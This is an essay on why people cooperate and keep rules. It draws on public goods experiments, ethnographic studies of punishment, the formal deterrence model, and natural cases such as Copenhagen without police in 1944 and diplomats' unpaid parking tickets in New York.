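If punishers act only when at least three others will join them, a group with exactly four punishers needs all of them. If one withdrew, punishment would stop and he would lose the benefits of cooperation. In a group with five or more, a punisher would do better to withdraw, because the others would still punish. The advantage of punishing in some groups balances the disadvantage in others, so the population settles at a mixture of punishers and cooperators who do not punish. These second-order free-riders cannot drive the punishers out. With this threshold, groups achieve about two-thirds of the gains from cooperation that they would achieve with the highest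 thresholds.

If groups form at random, a rare punisher bears the burden of signalling, finds nobody to join him, and does worse than the rest. If members are slightly related, at about the level that Boyd, Gintis and Bowles take to be typical of foraging bands, a rare punisher meets others like himself often enough for punishment to spread. Even then the benefit must be large enough, so punishers with a low threshold spread when *b* = 4*c* but not when *b* = 2*c*. The result also depends heavily on the total burden of punishing falling as more punishers join in. If four punishers together bore the same burden as one, punishment would survive only if punishers were already much more common. Signalling must also be burdensome enough that people do not gain by bluffing.

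Another explanation requires neither competition between groups nor signals. In *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) simulated agents who punished only some of the time, cooperated later if punished, and belonged to several overlapping groups. Under these conditions, agents who punished did well enough as individuals for punishment to evolve in fairly large groups. The simulations support the idea that punishing often brings the punisher a net benefit, provided that the offender stays and cooperates later.

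Several models can explain why people punish free-riders, so the punishment alone does not show which model is right. Researchers can test some of the models' assumptions directly. Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, ran a public goods game in which the effect of a punishment depended on how many players chose to punish. Ten students played for ten rounds and could send one another messages. A new group of ten then replaced them, and in one of the two experiments the experimenters read the newcomers advice written by the previous group. Over these generations, groups learned to coordinate their punishment. So people can pass on the practice of punishing together, as well as that of giving.

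### Fining the people who give

All of these models assume that punishers target rule-breakers. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, found that this is often false. They ran the four-player game with 1,120 university students in 16 cities, from Boston to Riyadh. Each group stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Each token a player spent on punishment took three from the target. They counted punishment as antisocial when a player fined someone who had given at least as much as he had.

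Contributions dwindled almost everywhere without punishment and stopped falling with it, but at very different levels. Students in Boston gave an average of 18.0 tokens with punishment and 9.3 without, and students in Melbourne gave 14.1 with and 4.9 without. The average in Muscat was 9.9 with punishment and 10.0 without, and in Athens it was 5.7 with and 6.4 without. Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no statistically significant difference in the other five.

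Students in every city punished free-riders, and cities differed only slightly in how much. Cities differed far more in how much students punished cooperators. In some, students fined people who had given as much as they had, or more, about as heavily as they fined free-riders. The more of this antisocial punishment there was in a city, the less its students gave when punishment was possible (rank correlation −0.90). Free-riders in such cities also responded less to being fined, perhaps because giving more would not protect them, or because they felt no shame.

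Herrmann and colleagues think revenge explains much of the antisocial punishment. Players did not know who had fined them, but they could guess that it was a high contributor, and those punished more in one round spent more on punishing cooperators in the next. Other motives may include wanting to earn more than everyone else and resenting people who make one look mean. In a regression, antisocial punishment was also more severe among students from countries where people more readily excused tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare-dodging, and in countries where courts, police and contracts were less reliable.

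These comparisons cannot show that weak norms cause people to punish cooperators, since each city contributed a single pool of students and countries differ in many ways at once. Low cooperation could also be either a cause or a consequence of antisocial punishment. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*, a 2024 experiment with the prisoner's dilemma (a two-person game with a similar temptation to defect), varied how many of the other players cooperated and found that more cooperation led to more antisocial punishment. If that holds in groups, then in cities like Athens low cooperation is more likely to be a consequence of antisocial punishment than its cause.

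The effect of punishment also depends on the task. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, ran experiments in southern Europe, where earlier research had found a lot of antisocial punishment. In the usual public goods game, it again undermined cooperation. In a second game, where the smallest contribution determined what the whole group received, punishment raised contributions substantially and players used it less. When one person's failure ruins the result for everyone, it may be easier to agree on who deserves a fine.

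Peer punishment therefore cannot make up for a missing norm in the way Glaucon's sceptic needs. The same fine produced different behaviour in Boston and Athens, so the fine alone cannot explain the results. Its effect depended on whether people already thought that free-riders deserved it and cooperators did not, and on whether those fined accepted the reproach. Participants had presumably learned these attitudes before they came to the laboratory.

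### Reputation and the choice of partners

People can punish an offender by refusing to deal with him instead of fining him. In the four-player game, suppose that Ann, Ben and Carla shut Max out and play on as a group of three, with each token in the pot still paying 0.4 to each member. They lose nothing by excluding him, since each still earns 0.4 × 60 = 24 tokens, as they did when Max was in the group and kept his tokens. Max still has his own 20 tokens but loses the 24 he used to get from their pot. Everyone would have earned 32 if he had contributed, so he has a good reason to reform if they will take him back.

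Partner choice, which Baumard and colleagues take to be the origin of fairness, avoids the second-order problem because a person who refuses to work with a cheat usually serves their own interests. Reputation allows people who have never met the cheat to refuse him too. If Ann tells Dan what Max did, Dan can avoid Max without having lost anything first. Theorists call this indirect reciprocity, because the people who reward or refuse someone are not the ones he helped or cheated. Models of it usually find that groups do better if their members withhold help from people of bad standing than if they spend money to punish them, since withholding help saves money.

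In 2004, Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd used reputation to solve the problem of second-order free-riding. In their model, people first decide whether to contribute to a joint project and then help one another individually. Members refuse to help anyone who did not contribute. Refusing takes less effort than helping, so nobody has a reason to leave it to others. This works only if everyone can tell a justified refusal from a selfish one. Otherwise, members would damage their own reputations by turning away non-contributors.

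Social exclusion can be very harsh even if those who impose it give up little. Fehr and Gächter quote an account of British mining communities during the strike of 1984, where people expelled strike-breakers from football teams, bands and choirs, and boycotted shops that served them. In chapel, strike-breakers had to sing on their own. The punishers gave up something too, such as a good goalkeeper or a convenient shop, but the loss was spread over the whole community.

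Reputation also has limits. It depends on people knowing what someone has done, so a cheat who can move to the next town may leave his behind. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* (2022) points out that the effort of tracking everyone's reputation grows quickly with group size, which makes it hard for reputation to explain cooperation among people who will never meet again, as in voting or paying taxes. Even when people know who the free-rider is, they cannot exclude him from every benefit. A village can keep him out of a hunting party but cannot deny him the clean air that his neighbours' restraint provides, and if he no longer needs their help, they have little to withhold.

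Reputation also depends on someone spreading the information. In *The cultural foundations of cooperation enforcement*, the economist Max Otto (2026) notes that people have no obvious reason to take the trouble to warn others about a cheat they already know to avoid. Otto treats this as the same problem that punishers face and asks which cultures make it easier to solve. In the resulting model, people rely more on reputation if they have close relationships of mutual help, if they think moral duties apply mainly within their own group, and if they care less about the distant future. They rely more on revenge if they believe that an injured person loses honour by failing to respond, and if they are patient, since revenge requires a sacrifice now and deters offences later.

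Otto compared these predictions with ethnographic data on 128 preindustrial societies and with surveys from 272 regions in 46 countries, and both sets of data broadly supported them. Societies enforce their rules in very different ways. The Pashtun moral code requires violent revenge for dishonesty, Chinese clans historically shut out offenders collectively, and Quechua farmers in the Andes relied on reciprocal obligations. Because the data on cultural traits come from sources such as folklore and opinion surveys, the correlations do not establish whether the beliefs or the way of enforcing rules came first. But they suggest that people learn how to enforce rules from those around them, much as they learn the rules.

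### Evidence from small societies

In most of the experiments, strangers at computers could reduce one another's earnings, usually anonymously. In a village, a person who confronts an offender has to go on living near him. Francesco Guala argued in 2012 that researchers had concluded too much from the laboratory. He accepted the narrow reading of punishment experiments, that they measure a psychological tendency, but found no good evidence for the wide reading, that they reproduce the mechanism that keeps people cooperating in real life. Anthropologists' reports on small egalitarian societies did not show individuals punishing free-riders at significant personal sacrifice. Where people do overcome free-riding, he argued, they usually rely on institutions that coordinate punishment and reduce the burden on individual punishers.

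The anthropologist Polly Wiessner had examined the question a few years earlier among the Ju/'hoansi, foragers in the Kalahari. She analysed 308 conversations for what people did when someone broke a norm. They punished mostly with words, from jokes and mockery to harsh criticism, and physical violence was rare. Several people often joined in, which lowered the risk to each of them, and they generally tried to bring the offender back into line without driving away someone they needed. Guala could cite this as support, because the punishers limited what they stood to lose. But the Ju/'hoansi sanctioned offenders frequently, so the lack of costly punishment among them did not mean a lack of enforcement.

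The Turkana, herders in East Africa, raided for cattle without a central authority to send them to war. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd reported in 2011 on a sample of 88 of these raids. A raiding party typically had several hundred warriors, most of whom were neither relatives nor everyday companions. A man who stayed at the back or went home early risked less and still shared in what the raid gained for the community. Some men did desert or show cowardice, and others in the community punished them, sometimes with a group beating or a fine. A man's age-mates might tie him to a tree and whip him.

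Turkana warfare is the clearest field case of peers punishing free-riders on a large scale, and the punishment resembles the coordinated model more than the laboratory game. The community judges the offence first, and then several men act together, so no single punisher faces the offender's anger alone. The study shows that punishment accompanies cooperation in war and makes it plausible that punishment sustains that cooperation. But it relied on what participants remembered and did not observe what warriors would do if the beatings stopped, and men may also go on raids for cattle and prestige.

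Manvir Singh and Zachary Garfield reached a different result in 2022 among the Mentawai, who grow crops on islands off Sumatra. They collected 444 cases of wrongdoing and found none in which a third party directly punished the offender. Victims and their families usually demanded payment. Third parties mainly mediated, helping the two sides agree on compensation and keeping quarrels from spreading.

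The two societies may differ less than they seem to. A Turkana deserter harms everyone in the raiding party a little, so no one person has a large enough grievance to pursue him, and the group has to act together. A Mentawai thief harms one family, which can recover its loss by pursuing him. Compensation rewards the people best placed to enforce the rule, so there is no second-order free-rider problem. Uninvolved people may therefore need to punish only when an offence has no particular victim, as in the public goods game or when someone lets down a common defence. If so, the Mentawai evidence counts against a general human habit of punishing on behalf of others, but it does not show how people would protect a common good.

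Bowles, Boyd, Mathew and Richerson replied to Guala in *The punishment that sustains cooperation is often coordinated and costly*. They accepted that laboratory games are poor models of cooperation in the field. But they argued that the games show people have the relevant motives, and that ethnographic studies show societies without formal coercion discipline defectors, often at some loss to the punishers. Experimenters have found some willingness to pay for punishment in all of 15 diverse populations. By this account, Guala is right that people acting alone seldom sacrifice much to enforce norms, but wrong if he infers that punishment matters little or that punishers lose nothing by it. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much punishers lose, which nobody has measured well.

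*Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016) suggests why lone punishers are a weak safeguard against serious offences. In its field experiment, passers-by saw staged violations of a norm, some small and some large. They were no more likely to confront the offender, or to refuse him help afterwards, when the violation was large, although people in laboratory experiments punish large violations more. They did worry more about retaliation. If this pattern is general, peers are best at correcting minor lapses, such as queue-jumping or laziness at work, and worst at dealing with the people who are most dangerous to confront.

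## Organised enforcement and what happens when it stops

Peers do little to restrain offenders they are afraid to confront, and in some cities they also fine the wrong people. Larger societies usually leave serious offences to wardens, judges and police, whom everyone pays. Richerson and Henrich note that punishment institutions seem to be more elaborate in larger groups, which suggests to them that much of this development happened within the last 10,000 years. Because such enforcement depends on particular people turning up for work, it can stop on a known date, so researchers can apply the removal test to a whole town.

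### What an institution adds

Suppose the four players of the public goods game stop fining one another and hire a warden. Each pays one token into a fund every round, and the warden takes 18 tokens from anyone who keeps their tokens instead of giving. If all four give, each ends the round with 31 tokens. If Max keeps everything while the others give, he ends with 44 − 18 − 1 = 25, so he does better by giving. A group that always gives is better off without a warden, because it pays the warden four tokens every round, whereas peers spend nothing on punishment when everyone gives.

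The advantage is that the group can punish second-order free-riding like any other offence. Carla gave her share but left the fining to Ann and Ben, and this showed only when there was an offender to fine. If she fails to pay the levy, the warden can see it in any round and fine her as he would fine Max.

Karl Sigmund and colleagues compared peer punishment with punishment through a shared fund in a 2010 model in which people copy those who do better. Peer punishers prevailed as long as nobody punished second-order free-riders, who leave others to pay for punishment, but contributors to the fund prevailed once it also punished people who had not paid into it. Arne Traulsen, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski gave people the same choice in a 2012 experiment. When the fund also punished second-order free-riders, most people chose it, although they had to pay for it even when there were no free-riders.

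People may need some experience before they want enforcement. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) had 84 participants play a public goods game for 30 rounds. Before each round, everyone chose between a group without sanctions and a group whose members could pay to fine or reward one another. Only about a third chose sanctions at first. By the end more than 90 per cent did, and they gave nearly all their tokens, while the few players left in the other group gave almost nothing. Many who switched began to give as soon as they arrived, and some also began to punish. This change was too quick to be a change of character, but it fits either prudence or a readiness to follow whatever norm prevails in one's group. The result shows that people can come to prefer living under sanctions, but it doesn't show that they need an outside enforcer, because the members did the fining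 themselves.

A warden also has to be honest, and somebody has to check that he is. *General Prevention* (Andenaes, 1966), a study of how punishment influences people other than the offender, suggests that few offences vary as much in frequency between countries as corruption and neglect of duty among officials. Where officials take bribes, citizens have less reason to fear the law. The levy therefore solves the problem of Carla only if the players can also dismiss the warden.

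Institutions also settle who did what and when a quarrel is over. A public hearing leaves less room for the revenge by guesswork that Herrmann and colleagues described, and a fixed payment lets both sides know that the matter has ended. This matters among the Enga of highland Papua New Guinea, where a killing can start a war between clans. In 2020, Polly Wiessner reported on more than 300 cases from Enga customary courts, in which respected local people hear disputes before the community. The courts mostly sought compensation for the victim and a way for the offender to stay in the community, and relatives often helped the offender to pay. Relatives who expect to share the payment have a reason to restrain a potential offender beforehand. As among the Mentawai, third parties were heavily involved but seldom acted as avengers.

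### The deterrence condition

The economist Gary Becker gave Glaucon's sceptic a formula in 1968. Let *g* be what a person gains by breaking a rule, *p* the probability that someone detects and punishes the breach, and *F* the size of the penalty. A purely prudent person keeps the rule if

*p* × *F* > *g*.

Most parking offences in New York around the year 2000 carried a fine of 55 dollars. If one illegal stop in five leads to a ticket, the expected fine is 11 dollars, so a driver who would pay 20 dollars to avoid searching for a legal space parks illegally. Ticketing twice as often would raise the expected fine to 22 dollars and deter him, as would doubling the fine. But if he can throw tickets away without consequence, the fine he faces, *F*, is zero, and no number of tickets will deter him.

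In the formula, doubling the probability has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Since Cesare Beccaria in the eighteenth century, most writers on punishment have thought that the probability matters more. Andenaes gives part of the reason. A cashier who embezzles fears scandal and ruin more than prison, and both follow from being found out. Suppose he counts prison as a loss of 10 and disgrace as a loss of 40, and the chance of detection is one in five. His expected loss is 0.2 × 50 = 10. Doubling the sentence raises it to 12, but doubling the chance of detection raises it to 20. On this argument, official enforcement also sets off much of the informal enforcement, because neighbours often learn of an offence only through an arrest or a trial.

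Deterrence depends on the risk that potential offenders perceive. Andenaes suspects that criminals tend to underestimate it and that many law-abiding people may overestimate it. Even impulsive offenders seem to respond when a change in risk is obvious. During the Suez crisis of 1956, Sweden saved petrol by banning most private driving at weekends, so anyone driving a stolen car stood out. Car thefts reportedly fell considerably on those days, although most of the thieves were young joyriders.

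### Small fines and shared judgements

Some successful institutions impose penalties far too small to satisfy the formula. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared communities that share pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation water. Where sharing arrangements had lasted for generations, users generally watched one another or employed monitors who answered to them. Penalties started low and rose with the seriousness of the offence and the number of previous offences. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule dating from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the high pasture than he could feed through the winter, and the official who caught offenders kept half of each fine. In some Japanese villages, guards who caught people taking wood or fodder from the common land could demand money and sake from them.

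A fine of a bottle of sake will not stop a farmer whose animals are starving. Ostrom's explanation was that most users will keep a rule if others do, so they mainly need assurance that others are keeping it, which monitoring provides. A small fine reminds the offender that others are watching and shows everyone else that he was punished. In the earlier example, the monitor lets Ben, Carla and Dan know that enough people are still giving. However, Ostrom was comparing cases, and communities whose members already trusted one another may have found it easier to set up good monitoring.

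Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast applied a similar idea to law in 2012. They argued that a legal order could work without a central authority to use force, because law can coordinate sanctions that ordinary people impose. Suppose a miller gains 8 coins by giving Ann short measure, and each customer who goes to another mill for a month costs him 5. If only Ann leaves, he is still 3 coins ahead. If Ben leaves too, the miller is 2 coins worse off than if he had been honest. But the other mill is a longer walk, so Ben will go only if he expects Ann to do the same for him one day, and if they agree on what short measure is. If Ann thinks a bushel should be heaped and Ben thinks it should be level, he will ignore her complaint about a level one.

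A law that defines the bushel, and a judge whose rulings everyone hears, give Ann and Ben the same answer. The judge does not need a prison. Medieval Iceland had courts and a public recitation of the laws but no executive to carry out judgements. Outlaws lost the protection and help of others. The model's weakness is that the sanction works only on people who need something from those imposing it. It can restrain a miller, who needs customers, but not an armed robber, who does not need his victims' goodwill. If Hadfield and Weingast are right about much of law, removing the police should do more harm to rules against strangers who attack and disappear than to rules that ordinary people can enforce by refusing to trade or associate with offenders.

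### Three ways for restraint to fail

To see what a withdrawal of enforcement does, the formula needs another term. Let *m* be what a person would lose in their own eyes by breaking the rule. A person with a conscience keeps the rule if

*p* × *F* + *m* > *g*.

When the police disappear, *p* × *F* falls towards zero. The minority whose *m* is smaller than *g* then have no reason to hold back, so offences should jump at once and come mostly from them. Alternatively, *m* might wear away slowly in nearly everyone, if restraint needs upkeep, or fall as people see others break the rule, as the conditional theory implies. Andenaes describes a chain reaction in which crime gradually attracts weaker characters, who are demoralised by seeing others go unpunished.

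Crime totals alone cannot show whether a rise in crime after enforcement stops reflects a widespread loss of restraint or offending by a small minority. In an example from Andenaes, a city of a million men has 100 rapes a year, and abolishing the penalty raises the number to 1,000. A psychologist might conclude that the penalty hardly mattered, because at least 999,000 men still commit no rape, but for the people of the city the change is a catastrophe. A serious crime can therefore increase tenfold while restraint remains intact in more than 99 per cent of men.

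### Copenhagen without police

On 19 September 1944 the German forces occupying Denmark dissolved its police, which, according to the National Museum of Denmark, they saw as a potential military threat. They deported about 2,000 officers, and the rest went into hiding. Trolle (1945), *Syv Maaneder uden Politi* ("Seven Months without Police"), is an account of the consequences by a prosecutor who had to deal with them. The Germans made no serious attempt to replace the force. In late October Copenhagen set up an unarmed watch, at first with only 30 men on duty at a time for the whole city, and later with about a thousand in all. Its members could seize people caught in the act but did not investigate crimes. Prosecutors received some 20,000 reports of crime over the period and replied to most of them, on a printed form, that they could do nothing for the time being.

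Theft rose as soon as the police disappeared. Preliminary figures that Trolle collected from insurers put daily claims at three times the 1943 level at first, falling to about twice the 1943 level within three or four weeks. Andenaes, summarising the episode, writes that thefts reported to insurers rose tenfold or more. The larger figure may reflect the value stolen more than the number of thefts. Thieves emptied whole flats, and Trolle also reports that claims, normally 35 to 50 per cent of premiums, rose to between three and six times premiums, a six- to seventeenfold increase.

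Robbery grew even more. Copenhagen's police recorded 10 robberies in 1939 and 116 in 1943. In November 1944 alone, the watch and the prosecutors heard of about 100, 40 in the first half of the month and 60 in the second. Robbers with pistols held up banks, post offices and passers-by, and others pressed a tobacco pipe into a victim's side as if it were a gun.

Even before this, the police had left most crimes unsolved. In 1943 they cleared up about 7,000 of 40,000 thefts and 13 of the robberies. The watch made some 3,300 arrests, about as many as the police normally made in half a year, though partly because it had to hold petty offenders whom the police would have released after taking their names. But the chance of being traced after a crime had disappeared. Courts imposed much harsher sentences, with little visible effect, and Trolle concluded that a good chance of detection deters criminals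 more than a severe penalty they will probably escape. Wartime Copenhagen is a poor place to measure the difference, but the observation is consistent with the cashier's calculation.

By contrast, traffic violations and similar open misconduct did not increase much, because members of the public stepped in to stop them. People also beat or poured water over thieves and black-marketeers they caught. Rumours spread of attacks on women, but hospitals admitted very few victims, and Bak, in *Forråelsen*, a study of crime in occupied Denmark, finds no evidence of the wave of rapes that people feared that autumn. Neither source can exclude a smaller rise, because victims often kept silent even in normal times and had little to gain from reporting an attack to an office that could not investigate it.

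Andenaes reports that fraud and embezzlement do not seem to have increased notably, and suggests that this is because the culprit is usually known once anyone discovers the crime. If so, losing the detectives changed little. But Trolle writes that his office turned away nearly all such complaints and that these offences went practically unpunished. Victims had little reason to report them, so the lack of a recorded rise is weak evidence. If fraud did stay level, either the fear of losing a job or a good name must have deterred clerks without help from the courts, or most clerks never wanted to steal.

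The ration coupon figures best show how ordinary people responded. Anyone who claimed to have lost their coupons could get new ones but normally paid a fine of about their black-market value, so selling coupons and reporting them lost brought no profit. Once the police were gone, nobody could collect the fines, and within about a month reports of lost coupons had risen sixfold. Some of the coupons may have been stolen in burglaries, but much of the increase probably came from households with no criminal past. Members of the civil defence service also began to neglect their duties once nobody could fine them, and young people gave up steady jobs to trade cigarettes on the black market. This fits Andenaes's distinction between acts people think wrong in themselves and acts that are wrong only because a law forbids them. For the second kind, the law is almost the only restraint, and people may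 start breaking it in large numbers soon after enforcement lapses.

Evidence from the first months in Copenhagen mostly suggests that deterrence failed for a minority of people in serious crime and for a larger group in economic regulations. The change happened quickly, which counts against a slow decay of conscience. Theft claims fell after the first weeks, which counts against a chain reaction of people copying one another, although householders may simply have bought better locks. Robberies kept rising in November, perhaps because more people were following others' example or because the same robbers had learned how safe they were. Trolle adds that everyday life went on fairly evenly and that people joked about going out to be robbed.

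All of this happened in a country at war. Bak reports that property and violent crime had already doubled during the occupation, and that women and older men contributed to the increase as well as the usual young offenders. Illegal firearms made crime more violent in the last years of the war. There are no statistics of reported crime for 1944 and 1945, so comparisons rely on insurers and people like Trolle. The Germans also deported more than 400 people they classed as antisocial or habitual criminals, which would have tended to reduce crime. Crime was falling in 1948 but still above its pre-war level, which might mean norms had suffered lasting damage. Nobody can separate the effect of seven months without police from that of five years of occupation.

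One episode bears on the theory of law as coordination. Many Danes thought that doing police work while officers were in German camps amounted to strikebreaking. People threatened members of the watch, and police clerks hesitated to return to work. In November an article in the underground newspaper *Frit Danmark* declared it a national duty to keep the courts going on Danish initiative. Trolle calls the article probably the most important event in law enforcement during the first three months, because it made clear where people stood. The prosecutors gained no new powers, but more people now knew that their neighbours would regard helping them as legitimate.

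### Police strikes in Liverpool and Montreal

Strikes take police off duty without a foreign army's involvement, though often amid other unrest. Nearly half of Liverpool's police stopped work at midnight on 31 July 1919. Looting began at about ten the following evening, went on for some days and affected about 400 shops, according to an official report quoted by Andenaes. The authorities brought in soldiers, special constables and police from elsewhere. The strike weakened enforcement without ending it, because more than half the force stayed on duty. It also drew crowds onto the streets.

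Montreal's police went on strike over pay on 7 October 1969 and stayed out for about sixteen hours. Robbers held up several banks that day, and in the evening crowds smashed windows and looted shops in the city centre. Taxi drivers, who had long resented a limousine company's monopoly on trips from the airport, attacked its garage, where someone shot dead a provincial police officer. The Quebec government called in the army and ordered the strikers back to work. Steven Pinker, then a teenager in the city, later wrote that the day ended his belief in anarchism.

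Sixteen hours is too short for people's consciences to weaken, so the Montreal disorder can hardly show how restraint decays. Only the police seem to have deterred the bank robbers before the strike. The taxi drivers were already angry about a particular grievance. The looters' motives are harder to determine, since someone may enter a broken shop because nobody will arrest him or because he sees twenty others doing it. Firefighters had also stopped work, and there had been political bombings in the city that year, so Montreal was unsettled even apart from the police strike.

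For the most part, nobody counted the people who committed no crimes when enforcement stopped. Andenaes complains that reports of such episodes do not show whether established criminals offended more or newcomers joined in. The Swedish psychiatrist Olof Kinberg, who studied the French Revolution and other upheavals, thought that existing criminals accounted for most of the increase in crime and previously law-abiding people for some of it. Nils Christie, a criminologist sceptical of most arguments for punishment, accepted in *Deterrence* that trouble follows when the police strike, so the dispute is about how many people cause it.

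### Diplomats' parking in New York

A better test would have the same offence, the same streets, records of who committed it and no war. Parking by diplomats at the United Nations comes close. Diplomatic immunity let them ignore parking tickets, but traffic officers still wrote them, which left a record of the offences. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, analysed the unpaid tickets of diplomats from 149 countries between November 1997 and November 2005. In the first five years diplomats left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid, worth over 18 million dollars. The most common offence was stopping in a loading zone, typically in front of someone else's driveway or business. About 7 per cent of the tickets were for blocking a fire hydrant.

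With *F* at zero, the simple formula predicts that every diplomat will park illegally whenever it is convenient. Andenaes would have expected something similar, since he lists parking rules among those that people soon break without enforcement. The table gives average unpaid tickets per diplomat per year for some countries, before and after the city gained an effective penalty.

| Country | Before November 2002 | After |
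|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Bulgaria | 119.0 | 1.64 |
| Nigeria | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| France | 6.2 | 0.14 |
| Germany | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Norway | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Even before the penalty, the average number of unpaid tickets per diplomat rounded to zero for 22 countries, including Sweden, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. Turkey and Oman are in this group only because their diplomats paid their fines. The ten countries with the worst records had about one in twenty of the diplomats but more than a third of the unpaid tickets.

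Fisman and Miguel compared the tickets with an index of corruption in each country, built mostly from surveys of experts and investors. Moving from Nigeria's position on the index to Norway's was associated with a fall of about 80 per cent in tickets. The relationship held after they controlled for national income, region and the number of cars each mission owned. It also held for offences late at night and far from the UN building, when diplomats were unlikely to be on official business, and for the most harmful offences, such as double-parking where it could block a narrow street. So something diplomats brought from home continued to influence them abroad.

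In the autumn of 2002 the US State Department allowed New York City to remove the diplomatic plates of vehicles with about three unpaid tickets. The city made examples of 30 countries, and unpaid tickets fell by about 98 per cent. Some diplomats might have kept parking illegally and started to pay, but when Fisman and Miguel included paid tickets, their estimate still implied a fall of well over 90 per cent. They conclude that in this case enforcement mattered more than the differences between countries. Those differences persisted at a very low level, with diplomats from more corrupt countries still collecting more tickets in roughly the same proportion as before.

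The sudden fall fits deterrence well. Kuwaiti diplomats' consciences cannot have changed in a few weeks, and if they had been copying colleagues who parked illegally, the habit should have faded more slowly. It is less clear why some diplomats obeyed when there was no penalty. They may have cared about the rule or their country's good name, or they may have feared trouble at home. Fisman and Miguel looked for evidence of trouble at home. A search of 504 European news outlets produced only 25 stories about diplomats and parking in New York, few of them about diplomats from the outlet's own country, and officials with many early tickets did not leave their posts sooner than others. A former city commissioner said that missions had rarely if ever punished their staff for tickets in the 1980s. Some countries may still have had stricter foreign ministries that never had to punish their staff because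 the staff obeyed the rules.

Goodwill towards the United States may also have reduced violations. Diplomats' parking tickets dropped noticeably after the attacks of September 2001, more than a year before the penalty was introduced, though tighter security could also explain this. Diplomats from countries that received American economic aid had about half as many tickets as others, after allowing for other differences.

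Enforcement also stopped for each diplomat on arrival in New York, since a ticket had consequences in the city they had left and none in the new one. If restraint fades without upkeep, tickets should increase the longer someone stays, and Fisman and Miguel found that they did. They put the increase at 8.4 per cent for each additional month, but their table gives time in New York as a logarithm, which would mean a rise of only about 6 per cent each time a diplomat's stay doubled. Tickets rose proportionally faster among diplomats from less corrupt countries. By their estimates, the increase was about two and a half times as fast for someone at Norway's position on the index as for someone at Nigeria's, but from a much lower starting point. This difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared each diplomat only with their own earlier record.

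The increase happened almost entirely before the penalty. It could reflect a weakening habit or, in line with Bicchieri's theory of default rules, newcomers learning from experience and from colleagues what they could get away with. Some groups seem to have been unaffected. Norwegian diplomats worked for five years among colleagues who parked in driveways and in front of hydrants without penalty, yet their average number of unpaid tickets still rounded to zero.

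## Keeping rules when nobody is watching

Parking tickets cannot show why Norwegian diplomats obeyed a rule that New York had no power to enforce. To separate the possible motives, a researcher has to remove them one at a time, which is easier in a computer-based experiment than in a city.

### A red light with no traffic

Gächter and colleagues tested rule-following with 14,034 people, most of them Americans who did small paid jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant moved a circle across the screen to a red traffic light and then over a finishing line. They began with 20 points, worth a dollar in total, and lost one every second until the circle crossed the line. The light turned green after 12 seconds. The researchers told participants that the fastest would earn the most, but that the rule was to wait for green. There was no penalty for ignoring the rule. Most people who waited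 earned about 35 cents, while those who did not earned about 85 cents.

The design is based on four motives for keeping a rule. People may respect the rule itself, gain something by keeping it, care about those whom a breach would harm, or want to do what others do and approve of. In the basic task, participants earn more by breaking the rule, and doing so harms nobody. They also act alone and under a pseudonym, so they have no reputation to protect. That leaves respect for the rule and expectations about other people, which people have even when alone.

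When participants began the task straight after the instructions, 70 per cent waited at the red light. When they first had to work out what they would earn by waiting and by not waiting, 58 per cent waited. Some people therefore seem to obey by default and reconsider once they notice what waiting costs them, but a majority still obeyed after working it out. Because a red light might trigger a habit from the road, the researchers also ran a version that replaced the light with a cross above a grey area, and 60 per cent waited. In a laboratory in Nottingham, 60 per cent of students also waited.

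The behaviour seems fairly stable. In a similar task, where the rule told people to put balls into the bucket that paid less, about 61 per cent obeyed, and 62 per cent of the same group did so a month later. When participants did the traffic light task alone three times in a row, after calculating what waiting would cost them, 50, 63 and 59 per cent waited, though a purely prudent person would never have done so.

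### Conditional rule-followers

The next experiments measured what people expected of one another. The researchers described the task to people who had not done it and paid them for accurate guesses. Nearly 80 per cent thought most people would find waiting very appropriate, 90 per cent thought most would find jumping the light inappropriate, and the median guess was that 60 per cent of participants had waited. Stating the rule was enough to create firm expectations, even though the rule had no purpose.

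Other participants said whether they would wait in each of five situations, ranging from one in which at most a fifth of the others waited to one in which more than four-fifths did. Their payment depended on their answer for the situation that matched what earlier participants had done, which gave them a reason to answer sincerely. On average, obedience rose from 29 per cent in the first situation to 56 per cent in the last. In a separate group, the situations varied by how many others disapproved of jumping the light, and obedience rose from 35 to 56 per cent.

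About 30 per cent of participants were conditional rule-followers, people who keep a rule if they believe that enough others keep it or disapprove of breaking it. Like Ben, Carla and Dan in the earlier example, they differed in how many others they needed. Around a third never waited in any situation. Across the baseline experiments, 22 per cent waited no matter how few others disapproved of jumping, and 23 per cent waited no matter how few others waited. The remaining participants' answers did not rise steadily with the number of others.

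Gächter and colleagues treat the 22 to 23 per cent as a lower bound on how many people respect the rule for its own sake. But the share who would obey if others neither kept the rule nor cared about it could be smaller, because each participant answered only one of the two sets of questions. Someone who would wait even if hardly anyone else did may have assumed that others would still disapprove of jumping, and someone who would wait even if hardly anyone disapproved may have assumed that most people waited.

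The researchers estimate that about 22 per cent of people obey when nobody else does, and that obedience rises by 0.39 points for each extra point of obedience among others. If 58 per cent obey at first and everyone keeps learning the latest rate, a rough projection from these averages puts the next rate at 22 + 0.39 × 58, or about 45 per cent. The following rates are about 39 and 37, and the series settles near 36. In this projection obedience falls by more than a third but doesn't collapse, because some people obey whatever others do.

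But people may react less to real offenders than to imagined ones. In another experiment, participants did the task a second time while up to six other circles replayed the moves of earlier participants. About 77 per cent of those who saw no one else waited in this second round. Seeing only obedient peers raised the rate slightly, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Seeing one rule-breaker among two or more peers lowered it by about eight percentage points. When all six peers broke the rule, 55 per cent still waited.

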